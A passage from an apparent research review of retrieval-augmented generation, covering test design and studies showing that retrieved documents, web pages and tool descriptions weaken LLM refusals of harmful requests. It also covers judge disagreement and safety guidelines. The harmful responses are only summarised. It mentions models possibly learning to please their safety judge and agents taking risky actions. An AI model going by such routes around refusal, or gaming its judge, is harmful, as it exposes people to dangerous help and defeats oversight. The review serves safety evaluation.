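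Given only the transcript, seven models from four providers accepted 87% to 97% of these false assurances. Balakavi then had the models extract only the products, quantities, budget and deadline, and used ordinary code to compare them with the price list and the installation policy. This procedure caught 81% to 90% of the bad deals with each of the seven models.

Those percentages come from only 31 deals, so the range from 81% to 90% is the difference between 25 deals and 28. The 95% confidence intervals are 64–91% for the lowest result and 75–97% for the highest, so the study can't show that the procedure works equally well for all seven models. The models were also tested on the same 31 deals, so any peculiarity of those deals would have affected every result. Even if the seven were a random sample of all models, seven successes out of seven would be compatible with failure in about a third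 of models.

The agreement also arises because code makes the decision. Balakavi isolated this step on all 100 calls by keeping each model's extracted facts and changing only what checked the budget and deadline. The table shows how often each version identified exactly the right set of problems.

| Model | The model does the check | Code does the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 85% |
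| o3-mini | 62% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 80% |

With code, all five models finished within 5 points of each other, although the gain ranged from 4 points to 42. This interaction changes the size of the benefit but not the conclusion that the method helps. The result supports not relying on the model for the step where models differ.

This doesn't show that supplying evidence affects every model the same way. When Balakavi put the same records into the prompt as text and asked for a verdict, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 41% to 18%. The model caught more real problems but also reported many that didn't exist.

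The strategy needs rules exact enough to program. Balakavi predicted at least 85% accuracy on a second task, auditing price quotes against company rules, but found no set of rules that scored above about 68%. Three quotes with identical details had three different official answers, so the low score is probably due to a flaw in the task, but the strategy has succeeded on only one kind of task. It still depends on a model to extract the facts, and an error there produces a confident wrong answer. Balakavi discloses working for a company that sells sales software built this way.

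### The placebo problem

A grounding method can also appear to work when any added text would have had the same effect. Researchers can test for this by giving the model text of the same length and format that contains no useful evidence, much as medical researchers give some patients a placebo.

Restating the facts lowered the order effect by 35.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B, but irrelevant text of the same length lowered it by 25.8. In Qwen3.6-27B, irrelevant text accounted for 15.0 of the 23.4 points. Without this control, a researcher would have credited the restated facts with the entire improvement, although adding irrelevant text produced about two thirds or more of it. In the 9B model, the irrelevant text raised the order effect by about 18 points, so restating the facts looks harmful compared with an unchanged prompt but helpful compared with irrelevant text.

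*Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection* (Leo, Min and colleagues, 2026) applied such controls to patents. When an examiner rejects part of a patent application, the applicant rewrites it. Four models wrote these revisions for 100 real cases, with and without three examples of earlier rewrites. The examples were either random or matched to the legal grounds for the rejection. In another condition, the prompt began with standard patent phrases. The table shows the change in the number of stock phrases per 1,000 characters of the model's text.

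| Model | Without examples | Random examples | Matched examples | Standard phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.99 | −0.16 | −0.13 | +0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.40 | +0.19 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.73 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.14 | +0.20 | −0.27 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o-mini's writing was less formulaic with matched examples, but random examples and standard phrases produced shifts of a similar size. None of the shifts from the examples was statistically significant, so the table shows no detectable effect from any of the examples, and the similar sizes aren't evidence that all three additions work in the same way. The examples also barely changed how well the rewriting targeted the part that the examiner had rejected, and a search for examples with similar meaning did no better.

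The table's mixture of positive and negative numbers does not establish that the method helps some models and harms others, because noise can produce the same mixture. Leo and colleagues tentatively sort the models into types on the basis of this mixture. In a trial with ten cases, random examples raised GPT-5.4's rate of stock phrases by 0.84, but in the full experiment they lowered it by 0.12. Showing that a method's effect reverses between two models requires enough data to find a gain in one and a loss in the other, each beyond the margin of error.

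### A workable test

A test that takes these problems into account could work as follows.

1. Choose several models that differ in size, developer and accuracy without documents, including the one that will go into use.
2. Give every model the same questions in four conditions: no evidence, placebo text, the method's evidence and oracle evidence. Keep the instructions the same, and set any adjustable parts of the method on separate questions.
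3. For each model, count the answers gained and the answers lost, and count refusals separately.
4. Repeat the runs to find out how much the results vary by themselves.
5. Run the test again whenever the model changes.

The four conditions make it possible to say how much of the available benefit a method delivers. Xia calculates this as:

recovered share = (score with the method − score with no evidence) / (score with oracle evidence − score with no evidence)

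Suppose two systems each gain 0.30 from their documents, but oracle evidence would have given the first 0.40 and the second 0.80. The first recovers 75% of the available benefit and the second 37.5%. The formula makes no sense if oracle evidence doesn't help, which can happen when a model already knows the answers. It also hides losses when gains offset them, so the counts in step 3 are still necessary.

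Tests need repeating even at the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. When Balakavi repeated the test in which the model did the check, GPT-5 went from 64% to 58% and o3-mini from 62% to 71%. A single run could have made a useless method appear to improve results by several points.

The number of questions limits what the test can show. Suppose a method corrects 40 of a model's answers on 500 questions and spoils 20. The net gain is 4 points, with a margin of error of about 3. The margin for comparing two models' gains is larger, roughly 4.3 points, so 500 questions would often miss a moderate difference between them. With 2,000 questions, that margin falls to about 2.1 points. Small tests are also bad at ruling out harm. If a method spoils none of 100 answers that the model had right, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

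If the method helps every tested model by more than the margin of error and rarely makes them get wrong a question they could already answer, a general recommendation is reasonable, though an untested model could be an exception. If it clearly helps some models and harms others, the recommendation should name the models it applies to. If the results are too uncertain to tell, testing more questions will usually help more than testing another model.

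Zhou treats a model, its settings and the software that runs it as one unit, because that is what people use. A compressed version, a different temperature or an unannounced update by the provider therefore counts as a change of model, and can make an earlier result out of date.

With four models, four conditions, 500 questions and three repetitions, the full test needs 24,000 answers, and replacing one model later needs another 6,000. For comparison, Leo and colleagues made 9,600 model calls, Xia collected 18,000 answers, and the experiment on restating and organising evidence took 150,000 requests. Balakavi's worked example puts a short call to a cheap model at about $0.0002 and implies roughly $0.013 for GPT-5. At those prices, 24,000 answers would cost between about $5 and $320, and more with long documents. Writing reliable answers and finding oracle passages would probably cost more,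 but the same questions can be reused for later models.

A developer who can't run the whole test after a model update can start with the questions that the new model answers correctly without documents. Running those questions again with the method's evidence shows how many correct answers become wrong, which is the harm an average gain is most likely to hide.

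## Does retrieval make models more willing to answer harmful requests?

In most of the tests so far, a model did well if it answered the question. When a request could help someone hurt people, the model should instead decline or offer only safe information. Developers teach this behaviour in post-training, mostly with requests that come without documents.

Until 2025 there was little reason to expect ordinary documents to undo that training. If a model refuses harmful requests and its documents contain no harmful instructions, the two together should be as safe as the model alone. As mentioned earlier, the conventional view was even that trusted documents would make a model safer. (Documents supplied in order to improve safety are a separate case.)

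### Refusal, harmfulness and accuracy

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, but models decline for different reasons. Indira Saravanan and Fraser describe how Phi-4 responded to a violent request. Without documents, it called the request inappropriate and suggested where to get help. With unrelated documents, it replied that they were about gardening and didn't contain the answer. Both replies are safe, but the second doesn't show that the model would refuse if a document did contain the answer.

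Judged harmfulness is the share of responses that an automated safety judge, usually another language model, labels unsafe. Accuracy is the share of responses that contain the specific harmful information in a reference answer. Wrong instructions can still be harmful. Judges can also fail to label accurate responses unsafe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that many of these responses described historical events or nonviolent crimes, or included a disclaimer that they were for education only.

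Accuracy depends on knowledge as well as willingness:

accuracy = share of requests answered × share of those answers that are correct

Suppose a model answers half of all harmful requests and gets 30% of those answers right, so its accuracy across all the requests is 15%. If documents raise the share of answers that are right from 30% to 90%, accuracy triples to 45%, even though the model is no more willing to answer.

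### The study that overturned the expectation

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without documents. For each question, a BM25 search picked five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and the prompt included an instruction to use only those. Llama Guard 2, a safety model, judged the responses. With documents, the share of unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories they covered rose from 7 of 16 to all 16.

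An and colleagues labelled a set of five retrieved paragraphs unsafe if two judge models agreed that at least one of the paragraphs was unsafe. This applied to 5.3% of the questions. The table shows the share of unsafe responses for seven of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
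| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents made every model much less safe, but they were too rare to explain most of the harm. About 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses came with documents labelled safe. Some of those labels were probably wrong, since a paragraph counted as unsafe only if both judges objected. But if safe documents had no effect on Llama-3-8B, about 24% of the sets labelled safe would actually have to be unsafe, several times the share that the judges found unsafe.

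Retrieval barely changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety, but it made Llama-3-8B, which was just as safe without documents, much less safe. Zephyr was already so unsafe that safe documents made little difference.

Gemma-7B became slightly safer when given safe documents, but An and colleagues consider this result misleading because the model was bad at reading the documents. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%. The other models answered at least 63.6% correctly and refused fewer than 5%. A model that often can't find answers in documents will also miss some harmful ones.

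All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) later found similar increases in other models on 313 harmful instructions, also with Wikipedia passages. Harmful responses rose from 14.3% to 51.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 8.8% to 17.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 1.9% to 11.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Mistral-NeMo model.

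### Separating the answer from the topic

An ordinary search adds text, brings up the topic and may supply the answer, all at once. In September 2026, Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated these effects with the four conditions described earlier: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without it, and random documents.

The 346 questions cover 20 kinds of harm, from fraud to terrorism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them from Wikipedia articles that contained usable harmful information. GPT-4.1-mini checked that the document meant to contain the answer had at least part of it, and that the on-topic documents did not. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful information in the reference answer.

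| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | On-topic documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A document containing the answer greatly increased accuracy in every model, and random documents reduced it to almost nothing. On-topic documents lowered accuracy for Gemma, Llama and Ministral. They raised it slightly for Phi-4 and Qwen, by about eight and five questions respectively, which could easily be chance.

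Judged harmfulness followed a similar pattern, except in Qwen. With on-topic documents, Qwen gave clearly more harmful responses than with none, although its accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. In one example, it refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it first said that they didn't contain the answer, then described a procedure. Many of Qwen's additional harmful responses must have lacked the specific information in the reference answer, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

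Models that were better at reading harmless documents tended to give less accurate harmful answers (a correlation of −0.70), the opposite of what Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected. This may be because the more capable models also have better safety training. However, with only five models, a correlation that strong would appear by chance about one time in five.

The comparison with the no-document prompts has the baseline problem described earlier, because the prompts with documents also told the models to use only those documents. Gemma's rate may therefore have fallen from 25.7% to 8.7% because it followed that instruction, not because it became more cautious.

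Comparing on-topic with random documents is better because the instruction was the same for both. On-topic documents produced more accurate harmful answers in all five models, with increases ranging from 4.0 points for Llama to 17.9 for Ministral. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that their experiments mostly don't support the idea that a dangerous topic draws harmful information out of a model's memory, but the evidence against that idea seems weaker than they suggest.

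### How far do safety judges agree?

Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three judge models, Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, and counted a response as harmful if at least two flagged it. They measured agreement between each pair of judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma.

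Most responses were safe, so even a moderate kappa means that two judges gave most of them the same label. Disagreement is easier to see among the responses that at least one judge flagged. Based on how often each judge flagged a response, Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed in flagging roughly 56% of these, while ShieldGemma agreed with either of the others on only about 40%.

The judges disagree partly because they cover different kinds of harm. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the responses about fraud, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard and 16.2% for WildGuard, probably because none of ShieldGemma's four safety policies is about fraud. The differences between conditions were broadly the same whichever judge was used, so conclusions about which documents increase harm are more reliable than any single percentage.

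A judge may also make different mistakes depending on whether the model had documents. It can easily recognise a short refusal as safe, but may mistake a harmless summary of an article about weapons for a dangerous response. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *LongSafety* that a judge can mistake an answer about defending against cyberattacks for a harmful one if it doesn't understand the source text. An and colleagues used only one judge for the responses, so such errors may have exaggerated the increases they found.

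Showing the documents to the judge creates another problem, because they can distort its verdicts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as judges and found that adding harmless Wikipedia passages changed their verdicts on 8.4% of responses. In a sample of 150 changed verdicts, 64% went from right to wrong. When the judges assessed users' requests instead of responses, the passages changed 10.9% of their verdicts on harmful requests, usually from unsafe to safe. The passages also made the judges less likely to flag harmless requests by mistake, so they seem to make requests look safer whether or not they are harmful.

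### Which explanation fits?

The clearest cause of harmful answers is the presence of the harmful information in the document, which explains why every model was most accurate when the answer was available. But the increase in accuracy doesn't show how much more willing the models became, because a document also helps a model that was already willing to answer but didn't know how. Llama-3-8B provides better evidence of a change in willingness, since it refused nearly all harmful questions without documents.

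*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines the opposite effect, in which harmful passages among the search results make a model refuse a harmless question.

Length doesn't explain the results of the four conditions well. The document with the answer did the most harm, even though it was supplied alone and the on-topic and random conditions usually had three documents. However, the researchers did not match the lengths. For one question, the on-topic documents had 33,864 characters, the random ones 8,261 and the document with the answer 9,217. The random condition therefore shows that a modest amount of unrelated text doesn't make these models less safe, but it did not test very long prompts.

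Tests with longer prompts give mixed results. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens to agents' tasks and found that some models refused more and others less at the same length. (An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web search.)

Lu and colleagues compared 16 models on 1,543 harmful instructions, with and without related texts averaging 5,424 words. With the texts, the share of safe results fell from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o and from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But each instruction was tested twice with a text, once placed before it and once after, and the result counted as safe only if both responses were safe. If the text had no effect and the two responses were independent, this rule would lower GPT-4o's score to about 54% and Haiku's to about 81%. The texts therefore seem to explain some of GPT-4o's decline, while Haiku's could be mostly due to the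 scoring. Because the texts were both long and related to the requests, the main comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of relevance.

Another explanation is that documents turn a harmful request into a summarising task. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to such tasks, and that once a model starts to answer, it adds information learned in training. They found responses that added such information, and others that misused harmless text. For example, one speech promoting climate change denial drew on a document explaining how to counter it.

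Random documents did not weaken refusal, which suggests that being told to work from documents is not enough to weaken it. But random documents also gave the models nothing useful to summarise, so the four conditions don't rule out that summarising relevant text weakens refusal. An experiment that varied the instruction and the documents separately could test this. An and colleagues ran part of such an experiment by also letting models use their own knowledge, and the share of unsafe responses hardly changed.

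### Agents that search the web

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (May 2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy reported more direct evidence that a page's topic matters. They gave eight open models harmful requests with real web pages, and scored responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 with pages on the request's topic and 1.72 with pages on other topics. Even on-topic pages that warned against the behaviour raised the average to 2.25. A page's stance therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect, although pages that encouraged the behaviour increased compliance more.

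The increase from warning pages was much smaller in some commercial models. It was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models.

The average for the open models also depends heavily on one family. Four of the eight are versions of Qwen2.5, and warning pages raised their scores by an average of 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other four. Three of the eight were also in the four-condition tests, and their results were fairly consistent across the two studies. Qwen2.5-7B was the only model that on-topic documents made clearly more harmful in the four-condition tests, and its score rose by 0.93 points with warning pages. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose by 0.17, and Gemma-3-12B's fell by 0.05. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether harmless on-topic text is dangerous may therefore come from which models each group tested.

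The types of request may explain some of the remaining difference between the studies. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for specific facts, which related articles often don't contain. An and colleagues and Nawal and colleagues also used broader requests, such as requests for persuasive or threatening messages, which a model can fulfil from general knowledge if it doesn't refuse.

Giving an agent tools can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.2-3B refused 82% of one set of harmful requests on its own and 65% when it could search Wikipedia. Most of the decline appeared with a single retrieved document, and better search results didn't prevent it. The paper suggests that retrieval shifts the model's focus from safety to combining information. But giving a model a search tool also adds instructions and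 a tool description to the prompt, which may account for some of the decline.

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that these descriptions can do a lot of harm by themselves. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. To find out why, they measured how well a refusal signal in the model's hidden states separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful request has a stronger signal than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

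| Prompt for Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 |
| Chatbot with harmless text, about as long as the agent's prompt | 0.916 |
| Agent, tools described in the usual code-like format | 0.740 |
| Agent, same tools described in plain text | 0.885 |

Added length barely weakened the signal, while the format of the tool descriptions weakened it considerably. Two other models showed the same pattern. A study that compares a chatbot with a searching agent may therefore attribute harm from the tool descriptions to the documents. Tool descriptions can't explain the results from An and colleagues, who put documents directly into the prompt, or the difference between on-topic and off-topic pages in the web study, where the model had the same tool in both cases.

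### Filtering documents or training the model

Harmful documents do not seem to cause most of the problem. Zhan and colleagues filtered out unsafe documents for a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to search and answer questions accurately. On the 313 harmful instructions, this lowered the model's rate of harmful responses only from 36.3% to 35.2%. A stricter filter might have removed more unsafe documents, but the result fits the finding that most unsafe responses occurred when the retrieved documents were safe.

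Training the same model for safety as well as accuracy lowered the rate to 0.2%, with no loss of accuracy on trivia questions. A smaller version, Qwen2.5-3B, improved less, from 63.5% to 15.0%. The training rewarded responses that a judge model rated as safe, and the same judge scored the final test, so the models may partly have learned to write responses that this judge rates as safe. The 7B model also ran searches for only 4.9% of the harmful instructions, compared with 68.6% for the version trained only for accuracy. Much of the improvement may therefore come from retrieving fewer documents, and the test gives less evidence about how safely the model behaves after reading them.

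## Do retrieved safety rules and guidelines make models safer?

An organisation can also supply documents to prevent harm. A laboratory may give a model rules for handling chemicals, and a hospital may give it a treatment guideline. These documents are correct and contain no dangerous instructions, which removes the clearest cause of harmful answers, but they can still distract the model or fail to cover the question.

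Developers can use a search system to pick safety rules and guidelines from a collection for each question, or they can put the same rules into every prompt. Fixed rules have helped more consistently than searching, which has had mixed results.

### Official documents in the laboratory

Official safety documents often made models worse at questions about laboratory safety, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LabSafety Bench*, found. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2026. (The lead author is a different Zhou from those in the earlier studies.)

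The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images, and 404 laboratory scenarios. For each scenario, models must identify hazards and predict the consequences of unsafe actions. In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. GPT-4o warned repeatedly about fire but left out burns and the danger of breathing the vapours. Experts checked the reference answers, and another model, o3-mini, scored each response by the share of reference points it covered. Without documents, GPT-4o answered up to 86.6% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 70% on identifying hazards.

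For the retrieval test, Zhou and colleagues built a collection of guidance from bodies such as the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the World Health Organization. The system put the two closest passages, cut to 500 tokens each, in front of every question.

| Model | Effect of the retrieved documents |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 | Notably lower accuracy |
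| Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B | Little change or lower accuracy |
| Mistral-8x7B | Higher accuracy on text-only multiple-choice questions |

The losses occurred in both the multiple-choice questions and the scenarios, and no model improved consistently. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on the study, notes that the journal received the manuscript in May 2025, so the models were already dated when the study was published.

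### Did the documents distract the models?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that accurate but general text draws a model's attention away from small details in the question. They call this "contextual distraction" but did not test it. A test would require placebo text and oracle evidence.

Search errors are a serious alternative explanation. Zhou and colleagues also tested ChemCrow, an agent that gives a model chemistry tools and retrieval, and it did slightly worse than the plain models on the multiple-choice questions. They attributed this to the search sometimes missing relevant information. Their own retrieval system could have the same problem, because a question may require facts about all four options and two short passages may cover only one. The document collection is less likely to be the cause, since experts drew the points behind the text-only questions from the same documents.

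Strong models also had little to gain on the multiple-choice questions. By the break-even formula, when a model is right 86.6% of the time, evidence helps only if it corrects wrong answers at more than six times the rate at which it turns right ones wrong. This lack of room to improve can't explain the losses on the scenarios, where the models had more to gain.

The scenario losses might partly come from shorter answers. GPT-4o-mini had the best score for identifying hazards, but it listed more of them than other models. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards, GPT-4o overtook it. If retrieved documents make a model write less, its score could fall even though its judgment hasn't changed. Repeating the retrieval test with a fixed number of hazards would show whether this happened.

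In another experiment in the study, GPT-4o wrote a hint about each question's topic without seeing the question. The hints, which averaged 139 tokens, raised Vicuna-13B's accuracy by 22.8 points and Vicuna-7B's by less, while commercial models gained little or got worse. General safety text therefore helped models that lacked the knowledge. Vicuna-7B benefited from the hints but not from the official documents, which were several times longer. The longer documents may have distracted it, but the evidence is indirect, and the hints also differed from the documents in wording and content.

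Training worked better than retrieval for Llama-3-8B. After the model was trained on part of the benchmark, its scores on the matching tests rose by about 5% to 10%. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected form of the answers.

### Clinical guidelines

Medical studies show how much the match between questions and documents matters. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions about the German guideline on oral cancer, with and without five passages from it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or made up details.

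| Model | Accuracy without guideline (1–5) | Accuracy with guideline | Change (95% interval) | Hallucinated, without | Hallucinated, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | +0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | +0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | +0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | +0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% | 2% |
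| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | +0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% | 4% |

With the guideline, the three weaker models became significantly more accurate and the two stronger ones did not. But on 25 further questions about the same guideline, all five improved significantly. DeepSeek scored only 3.68 without the guideline and gained 1.24 points with it, as much as Mistral. A guideline that barely helps a model on one set of questions may therefore help it a lot on another.

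Hallucinations fell sharply in every model, but the test made them likely when the guideline was missing. Models were prompted to give the official grade of each recommendation where possible, and 17 of the 50 questions were about such grades. A model without the guideline has to recall these details, state that it can't, or make them up. A made-up grade could mislead a doctor, but that isn't the same as recommending a dangerous treatment. The hallucination rate also depends heavily on who judges the answers and how. In an earlier round, experts found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers, and in 7.3% of those from a GPT-5 assistant that had the guideline.

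The study also failed to hide which answers came with the guideline. Experts could tell 98.5% of the time, so their expectations may have affected their scores. Claude's scores agreed closely with theirs, so it could share their bias, as Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore give most weight to measurements from the system's records, such as how often the search retrieved the right section (92% of questions). Those measurements show that the search worked, but not that the advice improved. Even so, bias alone seems unlikely to explain a fall in hallucinations from 42% to 4% across the five models.

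Retrieval did less well in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026), which gave Llama-3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B, a medically trained model, excerpts from American, European and World Health Organization guidelines on HIV. Many of the 63 questions came from US medical licensing exams. Both models' scores for comprehension, reasoning and knowledge fell slightly. The models often wrote that the excerpts didn't contain the answer, for example when asked which cells HIV infects.

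The verdict changed when Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues removed the questions that had prompted such remarks.

| Remaining questions | Llama-3.1-8B with guidelines | MedGemma-27B with guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Worse | Worse |
| Standard exam questions about patients | Better | Better |
| Complex patient cases | Better | Worse |

This comparison favours retrieval because it drops questions on which the search had visibly failed, and it relies on the models to identify those failures. It would be fairer to have someone check beforehand which questions the guidelines cover. The full results are a better guide to what a clinic would get from this collection, while the restricted results suggest what a more complete collection might achieve. Both are uncertain because, even before any questions were removed, the basic category had only 11 and the standard category only 10.

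Retrieval did not change the scores for potential harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because GPT-4o assigned those scores. On a sample of nine answers that doctors also rated, GPT-4o rated their safety 1.22 points higher than the doctors did on a five-point scale.

Coverage probably explains much of the difference between the two medical studies. The German researchers wrote their questions to fit the guideline, so it nearly always contained the answer. But coverage alone can't be enough, because the laboratory questions also came from the documents in the collection. The German system combined two kinds of search, re-sorted the results and supplied five passages, while the laboratory system supplied two. The studies also used different models. Testing both search systems with the same models and questions would show which of these differences mattered.

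### Retrieving only when it seems necessary

If guidelines improve some answers and worsen others, a system could retrieve them selectively. *When Retrieval Helps* (Oh, Kim and Choi, 2026) tried this for mental-health questions, using a small Gemma 4 model that the researchers had trained on counselling questions and answers. The system retrieved from a collection of 40 documents on coping, mental health and safety.

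The selective system works in three steps:

1. The model drafts an answer without documents.
2. It rates from 1 to 5 how much the user needs an explanation or coping advice, and whether the draft is too vague.
3. The system retrieves documents and writes a new answer only if the ratings are high enough. It skips the first two steps and always retrieves safety documents if a fixed rule detects a subject such as suicide or abuse.

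Oh and colleagues tested the system on 120 questions that experts had written to provoke six kinds of failure. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| When the system retrieved | Questions with retrieval | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 3 | 2.5% |
| Selectively | 7.5% | 3 | 2.5% |
| Selectively, with a lower threshold | 43.3% | 5 | 4.2% |
| Always | 100% | 11 | 9.2% |

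Most of the extra failures under constant retrieval were on therapy questions, where failures rose from 2 to 8 out of 20. Oh and colleagues suggest that retrieved text can make answers too directive or too clinical.

The experiment is better evidence for retrieving less often than for the selective system's way of deciding when to retrieve. Constant retrieval added eight failures. The selective system added none when it retrieved for 7.5% of questions and two when it retrieved for 43.3%. Retrieving for the same shares of questions at random would add about 0.6 and 3.5 failures on average, which is too close to the selective system's results to tell them apart.

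Retrieval also brought little benefit. On 100 questions from real patients, constant retrieval raised the specificity score from 3.92 to 3.97 out of 5 and lowered overall quality from 4.15 to 4.12. The original Gemma model, without counselling training or documents, scored 4.39 for quality and had no failures on the 120 difficult questions, although it more often gave medical advice that the judge considered inappropriate. In a small review, experts raised safety concerns about 9 answers without retrieval, 12 with constant retrieval and 10 with selective retrieval. These differences could easily be due to chance.

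*Contextual Distraction* proposes a similar order for laboratory advice, in which the model would answer first, then retrieve the rules and reconcile its answer with them. Oh and colleagues' system also begins with a draft but doesn't check it against the documents, so this proposal still needs testing.

A developer can also decide by topic whether to use retrieval. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, built a first-aid assistant that runs offline on a phone. The system adds a similar question and answer from the model's training data to each prompt. They switched retrieval off for seven topics where that data had gaps or misleading examples. For choking, for instance, the Australian and New Zealand guideline they chose calls for back blows and then chest thrusts, but the training answers mentioned chest thrusts once and abdominal thrusts 41 times.

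Retrieval raised the average score on 41 questions from 2.34 to 2.51 out of 5, a gain that could be due to chance. Scores rose by 1.25 to 1.75 points on four questions and fell by 0.75 to 1 point on four others. Salvi and colleagues report that the result depended on whether the retrieved answer followed the guideline. Turning retrieval off for certain topics can therefore help only where someone already knows about the gaps.

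### Rules written for the task

Putting a written policy into every prompt avoids the problem of finding the right passage. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to recognise unsafe images. Gemini 3 Flash missed 87.5% of them without a policy and 41.3% with one. Adding four similar labelled images, retrieved from a set of 50 difficult cases, cut the miss rate to 24.5%. The other models tested with the same policy benefited unevenly from the examples.

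| Model | Unsafe images missed, policy only | Unsafe images missed, policy and difficult examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.3% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.8% | 51.5% |

These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary images because the researchers kept only the 918 of 1,796 images that Gemini 2.5 Flash had misjudged without a policy. Only 46 of those were safe, so the test provides little evidence of how often the models would block harmless images. The published rates imply that Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged about 11 of the 46 without a policy, 17 with the policy, and 20 with both the policy and the examples. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flagging more images of every kind.

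Some of the benefit also came from having any examples at all. On a subset of 100 images, four random examples cut the share that Gemini 3 Flash missed from 51.0% to 38.8%, while similar difficult examples cut it to 27.6%.

The policy was also the main source of improvement on a second benchmark, which contains more than 3,000 real advertisements. With the policy, the share of unsafe content that Gemini 3 Flash missed fell by 56.6 percentage points. Adding difficult examples increased this reduction to 59.4 points, while ordinary ones decreased it to 55.2. When the examples came from older Gemini models, adding even the difficult ones gave a smaller reduction than the policy alone. The company had already refined its advertising policy many times, which may have left less for examples to add.

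*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that safety guidelines in the prompt helped every agent for which it reported results. The study used 328 simulated situations in which an agent might do something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. An agent passed only if a judge model gave its actions the highest safety score.

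| Model | Passed without guidelines | Passed with guidelines | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | +53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 53.6% | +44.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | +36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.3% | 42.1% | +30.8 |
| GPT-4 | 18.6% | 49.1% | +30.5 |
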